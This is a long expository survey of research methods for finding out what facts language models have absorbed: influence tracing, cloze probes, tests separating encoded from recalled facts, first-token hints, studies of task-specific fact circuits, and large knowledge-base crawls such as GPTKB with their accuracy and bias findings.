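An influence score estimates how much a training document affected the model's output. It can pick up a paraphrase, a page in another language or a piece of code that shows how to calculate a slope, none of which an exact search would find. Ruis and colleagues found answers to English questions in Spanish and Portuguese documents. But the score depends on the choice of loss, the Hessian approximation and the correction for document length, and a high-ranking document may be noise. For a single fact, it makes sense to use BM25 to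 find pages that state it and influence functions to find what else the model relied on. If the two methods disagree, retraining can settle the question when the model is small enough.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that tracing is especially useful for explaining what a model says. It notes that the documents that most influenced a model are not necessarily the ones it should be trained on next.

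### Closed models

Developers can use all these methods on their own closed models. Ruis and colleagues worked with Cohere's private training data, and Grosse and colleagues did the same at Anthropic. Liu and colleagues note that any company with a model's full training text could offer a tool like theirs.

Outsiders have much less information. With an open-weight model whose corpus is secret, they can still compute the gradient for any document they have. This lets them estimate how adding the document to the training data would change the model, but not whether it was already there. With a closed model, they have no gradients and often no probabilities either.

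If a closed model without a search tool continues a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training text, either in the original or quoted elsewhere. If the model doesn't continue it, that doesn't show that the passage was absent, because the developer may have trained the model to decline such requests or may block long quotations.

Outsiders can also search a public corpus such as C4 as a stand-in for a commercial developer's training data. Commercial developers collect text from much the same web, so a subject that is rare in C4 is probably rare in their corpora too. A public corpus is a much weaker substitute for tracing individual passages. The Hubble models showed that what a model memorises depends on when in training the copies appear, and a public corpus doesn't record the order in which someone else used the same pages.

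## Asking a model prepared questions

Outsiders who can't search a closed model's training text can still ask the model questions. Most such studies start from a list of facts the researchers already have and count how many the model gets right. The count depends heavily on how they ask, and recent studies have used this dependence to separate facts a model lacks from facts it holds but fails to produce.

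### Sentences with a gap

The best-known early test is LAMA, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They turned triples such as (Dante, born in, Florence) into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", with one template for each relation. The model ranked the words in its vocabulary as candidates for the gap, and its answer was correct if "Florence" came first.

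A different template can give a different result for the same fact. Jiang, Xu and colleagues, in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2020), pointed out that a model may fill in the right profession in "Obama worked as a ___" but not in "Obama is a ___ by profession". By finding better templates and combining them, they raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%. The model's parameters did not change, so some of the earlier errors must have come from the templates.

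A LAMA score may therefore understate what a model has stored, but it may also overstate it, because a model can guess an Italian birthplace from an Italian name. One right or wrong answer doesn't establish whether the model has stored a fact, so later researchers asked about each fact in several ways.

### Ten questions about one bassist

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fact was missing from a model (an empty shelf) or stored but inaccessible (a lost key). They drew 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and wrote ten questions about each, using another language model to generate and filter them.

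One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded this. One gives the model the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has it continue. The other adds a question about the bassist to the same text, since chatbots are trained to answer questions and may continue an article differently from the original.

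Four short questions, asked without the article, test whether the model knows the fact. Two direct questions follow the order of the article and ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article and the other in more casual wording. Two reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the short ones.

A model answers each question eight times, with some randomness, and another model marks the answers. The grade for a question is

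grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The grade excludes vague answers, so five correct answers, two incorrect ones and a vague one give 5/7, or 0.71. A fact counts as encoded if the model's grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the article, and as known if the grade is above 0.5 on each of the four short questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested each model with and without thinking, which here means writing intermediate text before the answer. They always measured encoding without it, so that the model could not work out the missing name step by step. Combining the results gives five possible profiles for a fact:

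| Profile | What it would look like for Love and Money |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | The model can't name Paterson even with the article in front of it, and fails the short questions with or without thinking |
| Recall failure | It names Paterson after reading the article, but fails at least one short question even with thinking |
| Direct recall | It names Paterson after reading the article and answers all four short questions without thinking |
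| Recall with thinking | It names Paterson after reading the article, but needs to think to answer all four short questions |
| Inference without encoding | It can't name Paterson after reading the article, but answers all four short questions with thinking, perhaps by piecing together other facts |

A model that reliably names a band's bassist but wrongly answers "Deacon Blue" when asked for the bassist's band has encoded the fact but fails to recall it for the second question. This counts as recall with thinking if the model answers correctly when given time to think, and as a recall failure otherwise.

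### Full shelves, missing keys

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on 13 models and collected more than 4 million answers. The table gives the share of facts with each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
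| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded far more facts, but the share they encoded and could not recall also grew. Most of the strongest models' remaining errors on these facts therefore come from failed recall. The smallest Gemma models had not encoded most of the facts, and this caused most of their errors.

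Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. GPT-5 failed the stricter standard on about 35% of the facts it had encoded. When only the two direct questions counted, it failed on 17%, about half as many.

The figure of 95% to 98% also applies to a rather favourable sample, because the facts come from the first paragraph of each Wikipedia article and websites copy Wikipedia widely. A model would have encoded a far smaller share of its whole training corpus, because its capacity is limited.

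### Remembering or inferring

The two encoding questions come with about a hundred words of the original article. A capable model might infer the answer from that context, so the test could overstate what the model has stored.

Calderon and colleagues have three replies. The answer never appears in the text the model receives. They discarded facts a reader could guess, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. And they turned thinking off, which leaves little room for reasoning in steps. In addition, Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, received the same articles and encoded only about 14% of the facts, so the articles don't give the answers away to just any model.

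But a larger model is better at guessing as well as remembering, and the filter for guessable facts relied on a language model's judgement. A stricter control would test a model on articles about events after its training ended. If it completed many of those correctly, it would have to be inferring the answers. Without such a control, a few of the encoded facts may be good guesses, although the name Bobby Paterson would be hard to guess.

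### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failed more often for obscure facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of their facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most visited. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Studies that found models ignorant of rare subjects may therefore have been partly measuring poor recall, at least for the largest models.

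Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. This reversal curse is much milder than the near-total failure Berglund and colleagues found with invented celebrities, probably because real facts often appear in both orders in training data.

In the multiple-choice versions, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it. However, a multiple-choice question about Paterson's band lists "Love and Money" among the options, so the model could start from the band and check whether Paterson fits, which is the direction it learned. It could then recognise the right option without having stored a link from Paterson to the band.

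Across 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success rate between questions worded close to the article and casual rewordings. The wording could still affect which facts a model recalls, as it did with LAMA. If each wording brought out a hundred facts that the other missed, the overall rates would be equal.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't directly know. It also shrank GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two. This seems odd at first, because the questions ask for facts that people recall rather than deduce, such as the name of a bassist.

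Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking merely makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of eight attempts is more likely to be right by luck. If so, thinking would increase the number of questions a model gets right once or twice, but not the number it gets right seven or eight times. The models trained to think also became more consistent, while the larger Gemma 3 models, which the researchers simply told to reason step by step, became less consistent.

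Thinking might also help a model infer the answer from related facts. But it recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, so Calderon and colleagues think it mostly helps the model retrieve what it has stored. For example, the model may write down other details about a band until the context resembles the original article. This evidence is suggestive, but the facts that a model hasn't encoded are probably more obscure, so the model may also lack the related facts it would need to infer them.

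### Supplying the first token

If a model has stored an answer but can't produce it, a small hint might be enough for it to do so. Psychologists have long known that hearing the first sound of a word often helps a person who has it on the tip of their tongue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They left out single-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer.

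On three sets of English quiz questions, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was 40% to 50%, and it didn't shrink with size, though larger models made fewer errors. A random token in the same place made every model less accurate, so the benefit doesn't come merely from starting the reply.

The hint in this experiment contains information, which is a problem because someone who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may say Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues dealt with this by pairing questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and with correct first tokens to which the model assigned about equal probability. They gave the model each question with its own first token in one run and its partner's in another. They used only questions for which the correct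 first token was not among the model's likely candidates.

The models followed either hint. Llama-3.1 8B changed its original answer on 74% of the questions when given the correct token and on 78% when given the wrong one. However, all four models in this experiment continued more confidently after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So the models have some information about the answer beyond what the hint reveals, but it is often weak, and we can't treat every error that the hint corrects as evidence that the model had stored the fact.

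As another check, Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the questions where the hint had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. This test is looser than Calderon and colleagues', because one success in 16 may be luck.

None of this gives a practical way to correct a model, because someone has to know the answer to supply its first token. Sok and colleagues tried using Llama-3.1 8B's confidence to select among 36 possible first characters. For two thirds of the questions, one of these starts led to the correct answer, but the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start.

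### Facts known to be in the corpus

Another weakness of quiz questions is that they are usually asked without checking whether the model had a chance to learn the answers. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, collected 3,254 triples from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia and searched the training corpus of OLMo2, an open-data model, for sentences that state them. They kept the 1,303 triples for which at least one such sentence occurs word for word. OLMo2 may have failed to encode some of these, but its training data did contain them. The check is only a rough guide for the study's Qwen2.5 and Llama3 models, whose training corpora are secret.

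They used the facts to compare six techniques for getting more information out of a model without retraining it. Two adjust the probabilities of the next token, two shift the model's activations, and two have the model first write down what it can about the subject and then answer with that text in the prompt.

Such comparisons usually report only accuracy, which can hide a lot. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One technique repairs 40 of the 400 errors and spoils nothing. Another repairs 160 errors and spoils 120 correct answers. Both end up at 640. Joo and colleagues therefore report two separate figures:

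gain = errors repaired / all original errors

loss = correct answers spoiled / all original correct answers

In the example, the first technique has a gain of 10% and no loss, and the second has a gain of 40% and a loss of 20%. Joo and colleagues also separate errors by whether the model gets the right answer at least once in 20 random attempts. A technique that fixes only the errors where it does may achieve little more than asking the question repeatedly would.

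The two techniques in which the model first writes about the subject corrected the most errors, including some that 20 attempts had not fixed, but they also made some correct answers wrong. This fits the idea that thinking works by rebuilding a helpful context, but it also shows that the model can write itself a misleading one. The techniques that adjust token probabilities, and one of the two that shift activations, often changed the rank of the correct first token but did not consistently improve it.

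Joo and colleagues also noticed that once a model had the first token of the correct answer, the remaining tokens were almost certain. This agrees with Sok and colleagues' finding that recall most often goes wrong at the start of an answer.

### Six ways of asking, 105 checkpoints

The experiments so far treat a fact as one thing that a model either has or lacks, and that different questions reach more or less easily. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this assumption itself. They used 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations, such as the capital of a country or the instrument that a person plays. For the capital of France, the six ways of asking were:

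- a sentence to continue, "The capital city of France is"
- a sentence with a gap and an instruction to fill it
- an ordinary question
- a multiple-choice question with four cities
- a choice between two cities, one of which is *not* the capital
- a statement to mark as true or false

Each question came in ten wordings. The researchers tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B on them, from early in pretraining to the finished chatbot. They counted a fact as present in a task once the model gave the first token of the right answer a high enough probability, averaged over the wordings and corrected for chance. They counted the model as able to do a task once at least a quarter of the facts were present in it.

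If all six tasks drew on one stored copy of a fact, the fact should appear in all of them together, apart from delays while the model learns a task. In symbols, for a fact f and a task t,

step when f appears in t ≤ the later of (step when f first appears in any other task, step when the model can do t)

OLMo-3-7B could fill in blanks from about step 70,000 and answer multiple-choice questions from about step 99,000. Suppose it could fill in "Paris" at step 70,000. If both formats draw on a single store of facts, it should also pick Paris from a list by step 99,000, once it can handle that format. If it first does so at step 300,000, or never does, the prediction is wrong.

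Elhelo and colleagues could test the prediction on 1,031 pairs of a fact and a task, and it failed for 47.9% of them. In a version of the model with 32 billion parameters, it failed for 50.3%. Stricter and looser thresholds gave failure rates between a third and a half.

The direction mattered a great deal. Facts that had appeared in one of the three tasks where the model must produce the answer usually turned up in the others by the expected step, in 40% to 90% of cases. Facts that had appeared in one of the two kinds of multiple-choice question did so only 3% to 42% of the time. (Both ranges leave out true-or-false statements as the target, a task the model learned very late.)

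This pattern suggests a less dramatic explanation. Picking Paris from four cities takes less knowledge than producing it without options, so a single weak record of the fact might be enough to pick the answer from a list but not to answer the open question. If so, each fact has one strength and each task has one level of difficulty, so a fact that is easier than another in one task should be easier in every task.

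Elhelo and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in the model's log-probabilities into parts. In the finished model, differences between facts explained 35% of the variation and differences between tasks 3%. Particular combinations of fact and task explained 23%, but would explain none if each fact had a single strength. Some of that 23% could arise because a probability can't rise above 1, which narrows the differences between the facts the model has learned best. The remaining 39% came from differences between wordings of the same question. So results for individual facts do seem to depend on wording, even if no style of question is better on average.

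### Parameters for one fact in one task

Elhelo and colleagues then examined four other models, from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters, all of which could already recall the chosen facts in every task. For each pair of a fact and a task, they trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and single neurons. The set had to meet three conditions. Switching it off should destroy the model's answer for that fact in that task, but leave other facts, and the same fact in other tasks, intact. Copying the set's activations from a normal run into a run with the country's name blanked out should restore the answer.

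They found such sets for most facts. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model was tested on countries' official languages, switching off the set for one task reduced accuracy in that task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts, changed by at most 8%. Copying the activations back restored between 69% and all of the lost accuracy. Switching off a set can therefore stop a model from answering "What is the official language of France?" but leave it able to pick French from a list. The sets were harder to separate for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions than for tasks in which the model produces the answer.

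Thinking seems to let a model use other tasks' sets as well as the task's own. In tests of a Gemma-2 model on landmarks and their countries, direct answers lost 20% to 72% of their accuracy when the researchers switched off a task's own set, while answers with written reasoning lost only 12% to 30%. When they switched off the most damaging set from another task, direct answers lost at most 8% and reasoned answers lost 11% to 31%. This gives some mechanistic support to Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovers stored facts, since a model that writes about a fact in several ways can reach it by more than one route.

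It is less clear whether each set *stores* the fact. The search favors sets that affect one task and not the others, so it finds whatever task-specific parts exist and ignores shared ones. A set may perform only the last steps in turning a fact from a shared store into one kind of answer. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because the copied activations already contain whatever earlier layers retrieved. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute and that they haven't counted how many sets hold any one fact. The facts they tested are also well-known triples that the models answer correctly in every format.

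### No single entry for Paris

In an ordinary database, (France, capital, Paris) is one entry that every relevant query reads, so correcting it changes all the answers. Elhelo and colleagues provide strong evidence that a language model doesn't behave like this, and moderately good evidence that the difference extends to how its parameters store facts. Separate copies of a fact would explain this evidence, but a shared core with separate routes to it would explain much of it too. Someone who relies on the model's answers would find it hard to tell which is the case.

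The difference does matter for changing a model. If developers try to remove a dangerous fact by training the model on one type of question, the model may still produce the fact when it answers another type or reasons in writing. The difference also matters for the philosophical question of what counts as knowing. Budding's account of tacit knowledge requires one inner state that causes a family of related answers, but for at least some facts, the models' answers seem to have several partly independent causes.

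For each fact, an inventory should record the direction of the question, its format and whether the model could think before answering. A test that asks in only one way can miss facts that the model would produce if asked another way. It can also overstate what the model can recall, since a model that can pick Paris from a list may be unable to name it without the list.

### What nobody thought to ask

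Even a test that used every format and wording would cover only what the experimenter thought to ask about. Psychologists call the same weakness in human judgment availability bias, the tendency to judge by the examples that come to mind most easily.

These studies mostly test facts that are easy to mark. Elhelo and colleagues used five relations. Joo and colleagues kept only triples with a single correct answer. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia and excluded any that change over time or that a model could guess. These choices make the tests more reliable, but they leave out most of what people write about on the internet. They also leave out nearly all the falsehoods, because a list of correct answers doesn't include the conspiracy theories a model may have absorbed.

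More questions of the same kind don't solve the problem. By the earlier estimate of capacity, a model with 8 billion parameters has room for some two billion facts like those in the invented biographies, so a list of 2,150 questions would cover about one in a million. A small sample can be enough for opinion pollsters because they can draw names at random from a register of voters. No register exists of what a model has stored, so nobody can sample it in the same way. The seven-digit article number that ChatGPT attached to the wrong paper on anti-inflammatory drugs was somewhere in its parameters, and no list of prepared questions would have included it.

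## Letting the model's answers guide the next questions

A search engine can find web pages without a complete list of them by opening one page, following its links to others, and then following the links on those. Researchers can explore a language model in a similar way, using a knowledge crawl. They ask about one subject, pick out the names in the answer, and ask about each of those in turn. They don't have to decide beforehand which subjects to cover, so a crawl avoids the availability bias of prepared questions.

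### From Vannevar Bush to Kyoto

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, carried out the first very large crawl and named the result GPTKB (KB stands for knowledge base). They started from Vannevar Bush, who described a system of linked documents in 1945, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The crawl works like this:

1. The model receives a subject and returns triples about it, or an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.
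2. The model sorts the objects of those triples into names and everything else, such as dates, numbers and long phrases.
3. Each new name becomes a subject in the next layer, and the crawl goes back to the first step.
4. After the last layer, software merges duplicates.

The first two layers look roughly like this:

| Layer | Subject | Part of the answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vannevar Bush | Affiliation: MIT | MIT is a name, so it becomes a subject in layer 2 |
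| 1 | Vannevar Bush | Birth place: Everett, Massachusetts | Everett becomes a subject too |
| 1 | Vannevar Bush | Number of children (wrong by one) | A number leads nowhere, so the crawl only stores it |
| 2 | MIT, Everett and every other name from layer 1 | New names, including Alan Turing | These become the subjects of layer 3 |

Within three hops, the crawl had reached Kyoto and the Boston Tea Party. The sorting step keeps it from drifting into translations and facts about words, as it did in early attempts, because these lead to more of the same.

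Merging is necessary because the model words its answers differently each time. The same relation can turn up as "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". Software gives each pair of relation names a similarity score, with 1 for the same meaning, and merges a relation into a more common one if the score is above a threshold:

threshold = 1.4 × ln(uses of the relation) / ln(uses of the most common relation)

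The threshold is always between 0.75 and 0.95, and rarer relations merge more easily. The most common relation has about three million uses, so one with 10,000 uses needs a similarity of about 0.86, and one with 1,000 needs only 0.75. For people, the software merges two entries if they have the same birth date, very similar names and 30% of their triples in common, which catches John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy. It doesn't check rivers, so the Elbe stayed in the database under five names, three times with a length of 1,094 km and twice with 1,091 km.

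Hu and colleagues stopped the crawl after ten layers. They had asked about 5.8 million subjects, and the model had returned an empty answer for half of them. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, again to ten layers.

Both crawls identified entities only by name, so the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich* shared one entry. For GPTKB 2.0, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, gave each entity its own number and a short description, and merged entities during the crawl. When "Munich" comes up as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the model receives that triple and the description of the existing Munich, the capital of Bavaria, which is enough to identify the film as a new entity. The database has more than 300 separate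 entries called "Faculty of Law", one for each university. The researchers checked 100 cases in which the model had matched a different name to an existing entry, and 91 were correct.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the triples | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
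| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Entities also in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |

Questions prepared from Wikidata, the database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, would have missed a large share of the entities in all three crawls.

### What GPT-4.1 named

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examines what v1.5 contains. People are the largest group, with about 1.2 million entities (19%), followed by films and companies with 2% each. In Wikidata, the largest group is scholarly articles (38%), and people make up only 10%. GPT-4.1 also produced many triples about why someone or something matters, including 1.5 million about notable works.

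Of 1,000 randomly chosen entities, 60% belonged to the humanities and 24% to the arts, but only 0.2% to science. Yet when GPT-4.1 classified all knowledge, its main branches included science, technology, engineering and mathematics as well as the humanities and arts. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model has a twofold worldview, but a simpler explanation is that the crawl follows only names. Photosynthesis is not a name, so the crawl would probably not follow it, even if the model could generate many facts about it.

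Of the nationalities recorded in the database, 31.5% are American and 12.4% are British. Indians make up 18% of the world's population but 3.6% of the entries, and Chinese people make up only about 1% of the entries. World population is a rough comparison, since the list includes dead people and is weighted toward famous ones, but a gap this wide must come largely from the English-language training text and the English prompts.

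The gender figures are easier to misread. Entries give a person's gender as female 196,000 times and male 168,000 times, whereas Wikidata has about five men for every woman. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI deliberately reduced gender bias in the model. But only about 22% of the people in v1.5 have a gender in their entry, and the model may mention gender more often when the person is a woman. The first GPTKB suggests this, since it had 15,000 female and 8,000 male gender entries even though 47% of its people were men and 37% women, judging by first names. Such a tendency would explain why v1.5 has about three female politicians with a stated gender for every male one. Some old stereotypes also appear, with nearly 40 female nurses for each male nurse and fewer than four female software engineers for every ten male ones.

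English makes up 91.5% of the content. When the crawl passed from an English entity to one in another language, it returned to English only 22.6% of the time, and less than 10% of the time for Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. Ghosh and colleagues infer that the model organises its non-English knowledge in separate clusters. However, a Japanese name in the prompt makes a Japanese answer more likely, which supplies more Japanese names for later prompts. The crawl would therefore show clusters even if the model stored everything together.

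Other results are good evidence about the training text. Tens of thousands of triples give the file name of an image, such as a company logo or album cover, which the model probably memorised from Wikipedia or Wikidata. The 18th-century dates spike at 1753 and 1758, when Carl Linnaeus published the works that founded the modern naming of plants and animals. Biologists still cite those years after species names. Dates become much rarer around June 2024, which OpenAI gives as the end of GPT-4.1's training data. Of the 232 deaths that the database places in 2024, fewer than 20 fall in June or later. Outsiders could use the same method to estimate an unannounced training cutoff.

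The crawl also shows the reversal curse on a large scale. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse must also be true, but only 16% of spouse triples have a counterpart in the other direction. Some of the gaps arise because the crawl stopped after ten layers and never asked about the people named in the last one. To check for this effect, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the right name 9 times, a wrong name 78 times and no name 13 times.

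### How the researchers judged accuracy

Because 100 million triples are too many to check by hand, Ghosh and colleagues drew 100 from each layer after the first and searched the web for each triple's subject and object together. They gave the top five snippets to another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which classified each triple as true, plausible or false based on those snippets. It classified 75% as true, and 80.5% as either true or plausible.

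This share stayed roughly level from layer to layer, although fewer and fewer entities in the deeper layers were in Wikidata. This is surprising because models usually do much worse on obscure subjects. The crawl may hide that weakness because the model chooses which facts to give and can leave out those it lacks, which it can't do in a quiz. Also, with only 100 triples sampled per layer, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so a modest decline could go unnoticed. In the first GPTKB, quality did fall with depth.

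For v1.5, Hu and colleagues also checked 100 triples by hand. They found 75% correct and 14% incorrect, compared with 75.5% and 19.5% in an automatic check of 1,000. The close agreement makes the figure of about three quarters believable. But the figure measures agreement with the web, which the model also learned from, so a popular error can count as correct. A true fact can also fail the check if no search engine finds it.

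Comparisons between the crawls are much less reliable. In the first GPTKB, built from GPT-4o-mini, the automatic judge rated 31% of triples true, 61% plausible and 7% false. It rated triples from the stronger GPT-4.1 false almost three times as often, probably because it distinguished plausible from false differently.

In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report that 92.8% of the triples were rated true and 0.5% false when the judge received a description of the subject. Without the description, the same kind of check rated only 80% true and 7.7% false. Some of the improvement over v1.5 may therefore come from giving the judge more information. People who checked 200 triples rated 94.5% of them true.

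Ghosh and colleagues also compared subject areas. Locations had the highest share of true triples, at 75.7%, and sports the lowest, at 67.5%. In politics, 72.7% were true, 27.3% were false and none were in between, which the researchers attribute to polarised political discourse. But 8 true and 3 false triples out of 11 would give exactly those percentages, so the sample may be far too small to support that conclusion.

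Their analysis of 50 triples they could not verify is more useful. In 32 of them, a real subject had the wrong object, usually a related one. For example, William McKinley appeared as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, although he had represented the 17th. Another nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The last nine had strange relations, such as a television series whose "method" was its number in a film database. The merging software probably caused these, so perhaps a sixth of the apparent errors did not come from GPT-4.1.

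### Crawls that end and crawls that don't

Neither of the first two crawls ran out of subjects, so it remained unclear whether a crawl would ever finish. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* with crawls small enough to run to the end, which they call miniGPTKBs. They restricted the prompts to one of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German companies.

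With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all ten crawls of each topic ended on their own. Those on Babylon took about three hours and 20 layers. Other models gave very different results on the same topic. The figures are averages, and the researchers stopped the last three models' crawls after 96 hours.

| Model | Crawls that stopped | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
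| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 |

Llama 4 Scout drifted off topic to Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947, and used made-up Wikidata codes as names. Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to a Babylonian king's name, creating a new entity each time.

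Whether a crawl finished also depended on the language. Crawls of GPT-4.1-mini finished in English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish, Swedish, Arabic and Polish, but not in Italian, German or French. In Italian, the model produced "the government of Elam", then "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period", then ever longer variants. The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the difference, since the English and Spanish crawls finished. The finished crawls ranged from 412 entities in Turkish to 6,016 in Russian.

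Giordano and Razniewski suggest that, as a rule for large crawls, a subtopic should be complete about 20 layers after the crawl first reaches it. By that rule, the first two GPTKBs, which stopped after ten layers, may not have completed any large subtopic.

### How little two crawls match

Giordano and Razniewski also compared repeated crawls with each other. They divided the number of entities that two crawls share by the number that occur in either. If one crawl finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, they share one name out of four, or 0.25. This overlap averaged 0.33 for the Babylon crawls, 0.41 for those on the series and 0.51 for those on the DAX. They had set the model's randomness to its lowest level, and raising it made hardly any difference.

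Different wording explains part of the mismatch. When nearly identical meanings counted as matches, about 58% of the entities in a Babylon crawl had a match in another crawl. The triples varied even more. The ten Babylon crawls produced 53,320 different triples, of which 1,160 occurred in every crawl and 32,461 in only one. On average, more than a quarter of the triples in a crawl appeared in no other crawl, so an eleventh crawl would probably add about 3,000 more, some of them new wordings of facts already found.

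What a crawl finds also depends on the path it takes. Giordano and Razniewski picked 20 entities that the first Babylon crawl had found and the second had not. The second crawl missed ten of them, including Yahweh and the Valley of the Kings, because it never reached the subject that had led to them in the first. It had found five others under slightly different names. In three cases the connecting relation was missing, and in two the model had classified a name as an ordinary phrase. The model does not lose an entity between crawls, so an entity's absence from a single crawl is poor evidence of a gap in the model.

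By contrast, the starting subject hardly mattered. Crawls that started from ten different subjects, including a king, a language and a little-known goddess, matched each other as closely as crawls that all started from Hammurabi did. General knowledge is so densely linked that most starting points lead to the same subjects. Hu and colleagues note that more than 93% of Wikipedia articles belong to one connected network.

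The simplest remedy is to run several crawls and keep the triples that recur. Giordano and Razniewski released a Babylon database of the 12,738 triples that occurred in at least three of the ten crawls. They did not check whether these triples are true.

### Found or made up

In one sense, a crawl always produces its triples rather than retrieving them, because the model's parameters contain no list of them. A triple can depend both on what the model learned from its training text and on the request for a list, and the question is how much each contributes.

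The number of facts the prompt suggests clearly affects how many the model gives. The prompt mentions 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, with most of the rest close to one of these numbers. Training is unlikely to have left the model with exactly ten facts about each of so many things. When Hu and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 answers had about 21 triples and 32 had about 38, although the parameters were the same throughout. The model also continued its own series of names, producing fictional characters such as Agent 71 and Agent 72, and Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI.

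On the other hand, a model could hardly give Linnaeus's dates or the file names of logos without having learned them. Many triples probably lie between these extremes. A model that has learned little about a person may still give the right nationality because the name suggests it, as tracing experiments have shown.

Repetition helps separate the two. In the Babylon crawls, the overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most information in Wikidata, and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata. Real citations also recurred more often than invented ones. But a recurring triple can still be false. When Hu and colleagues compared models for v1.5, a GPT and a Llama model both gave a wrong birth date for the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever. An error that two developers' models share may well have come from the training text, and an inventory of what models absorbed should include it.

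The model's capacity doesn't show whether it stored all these facts either. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4o-mini has about 8 billion parameters, or 79 for each of the 101 million triples. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of that size has room for about twenty times as many facts as the crawl collected, so it could have stored them all.

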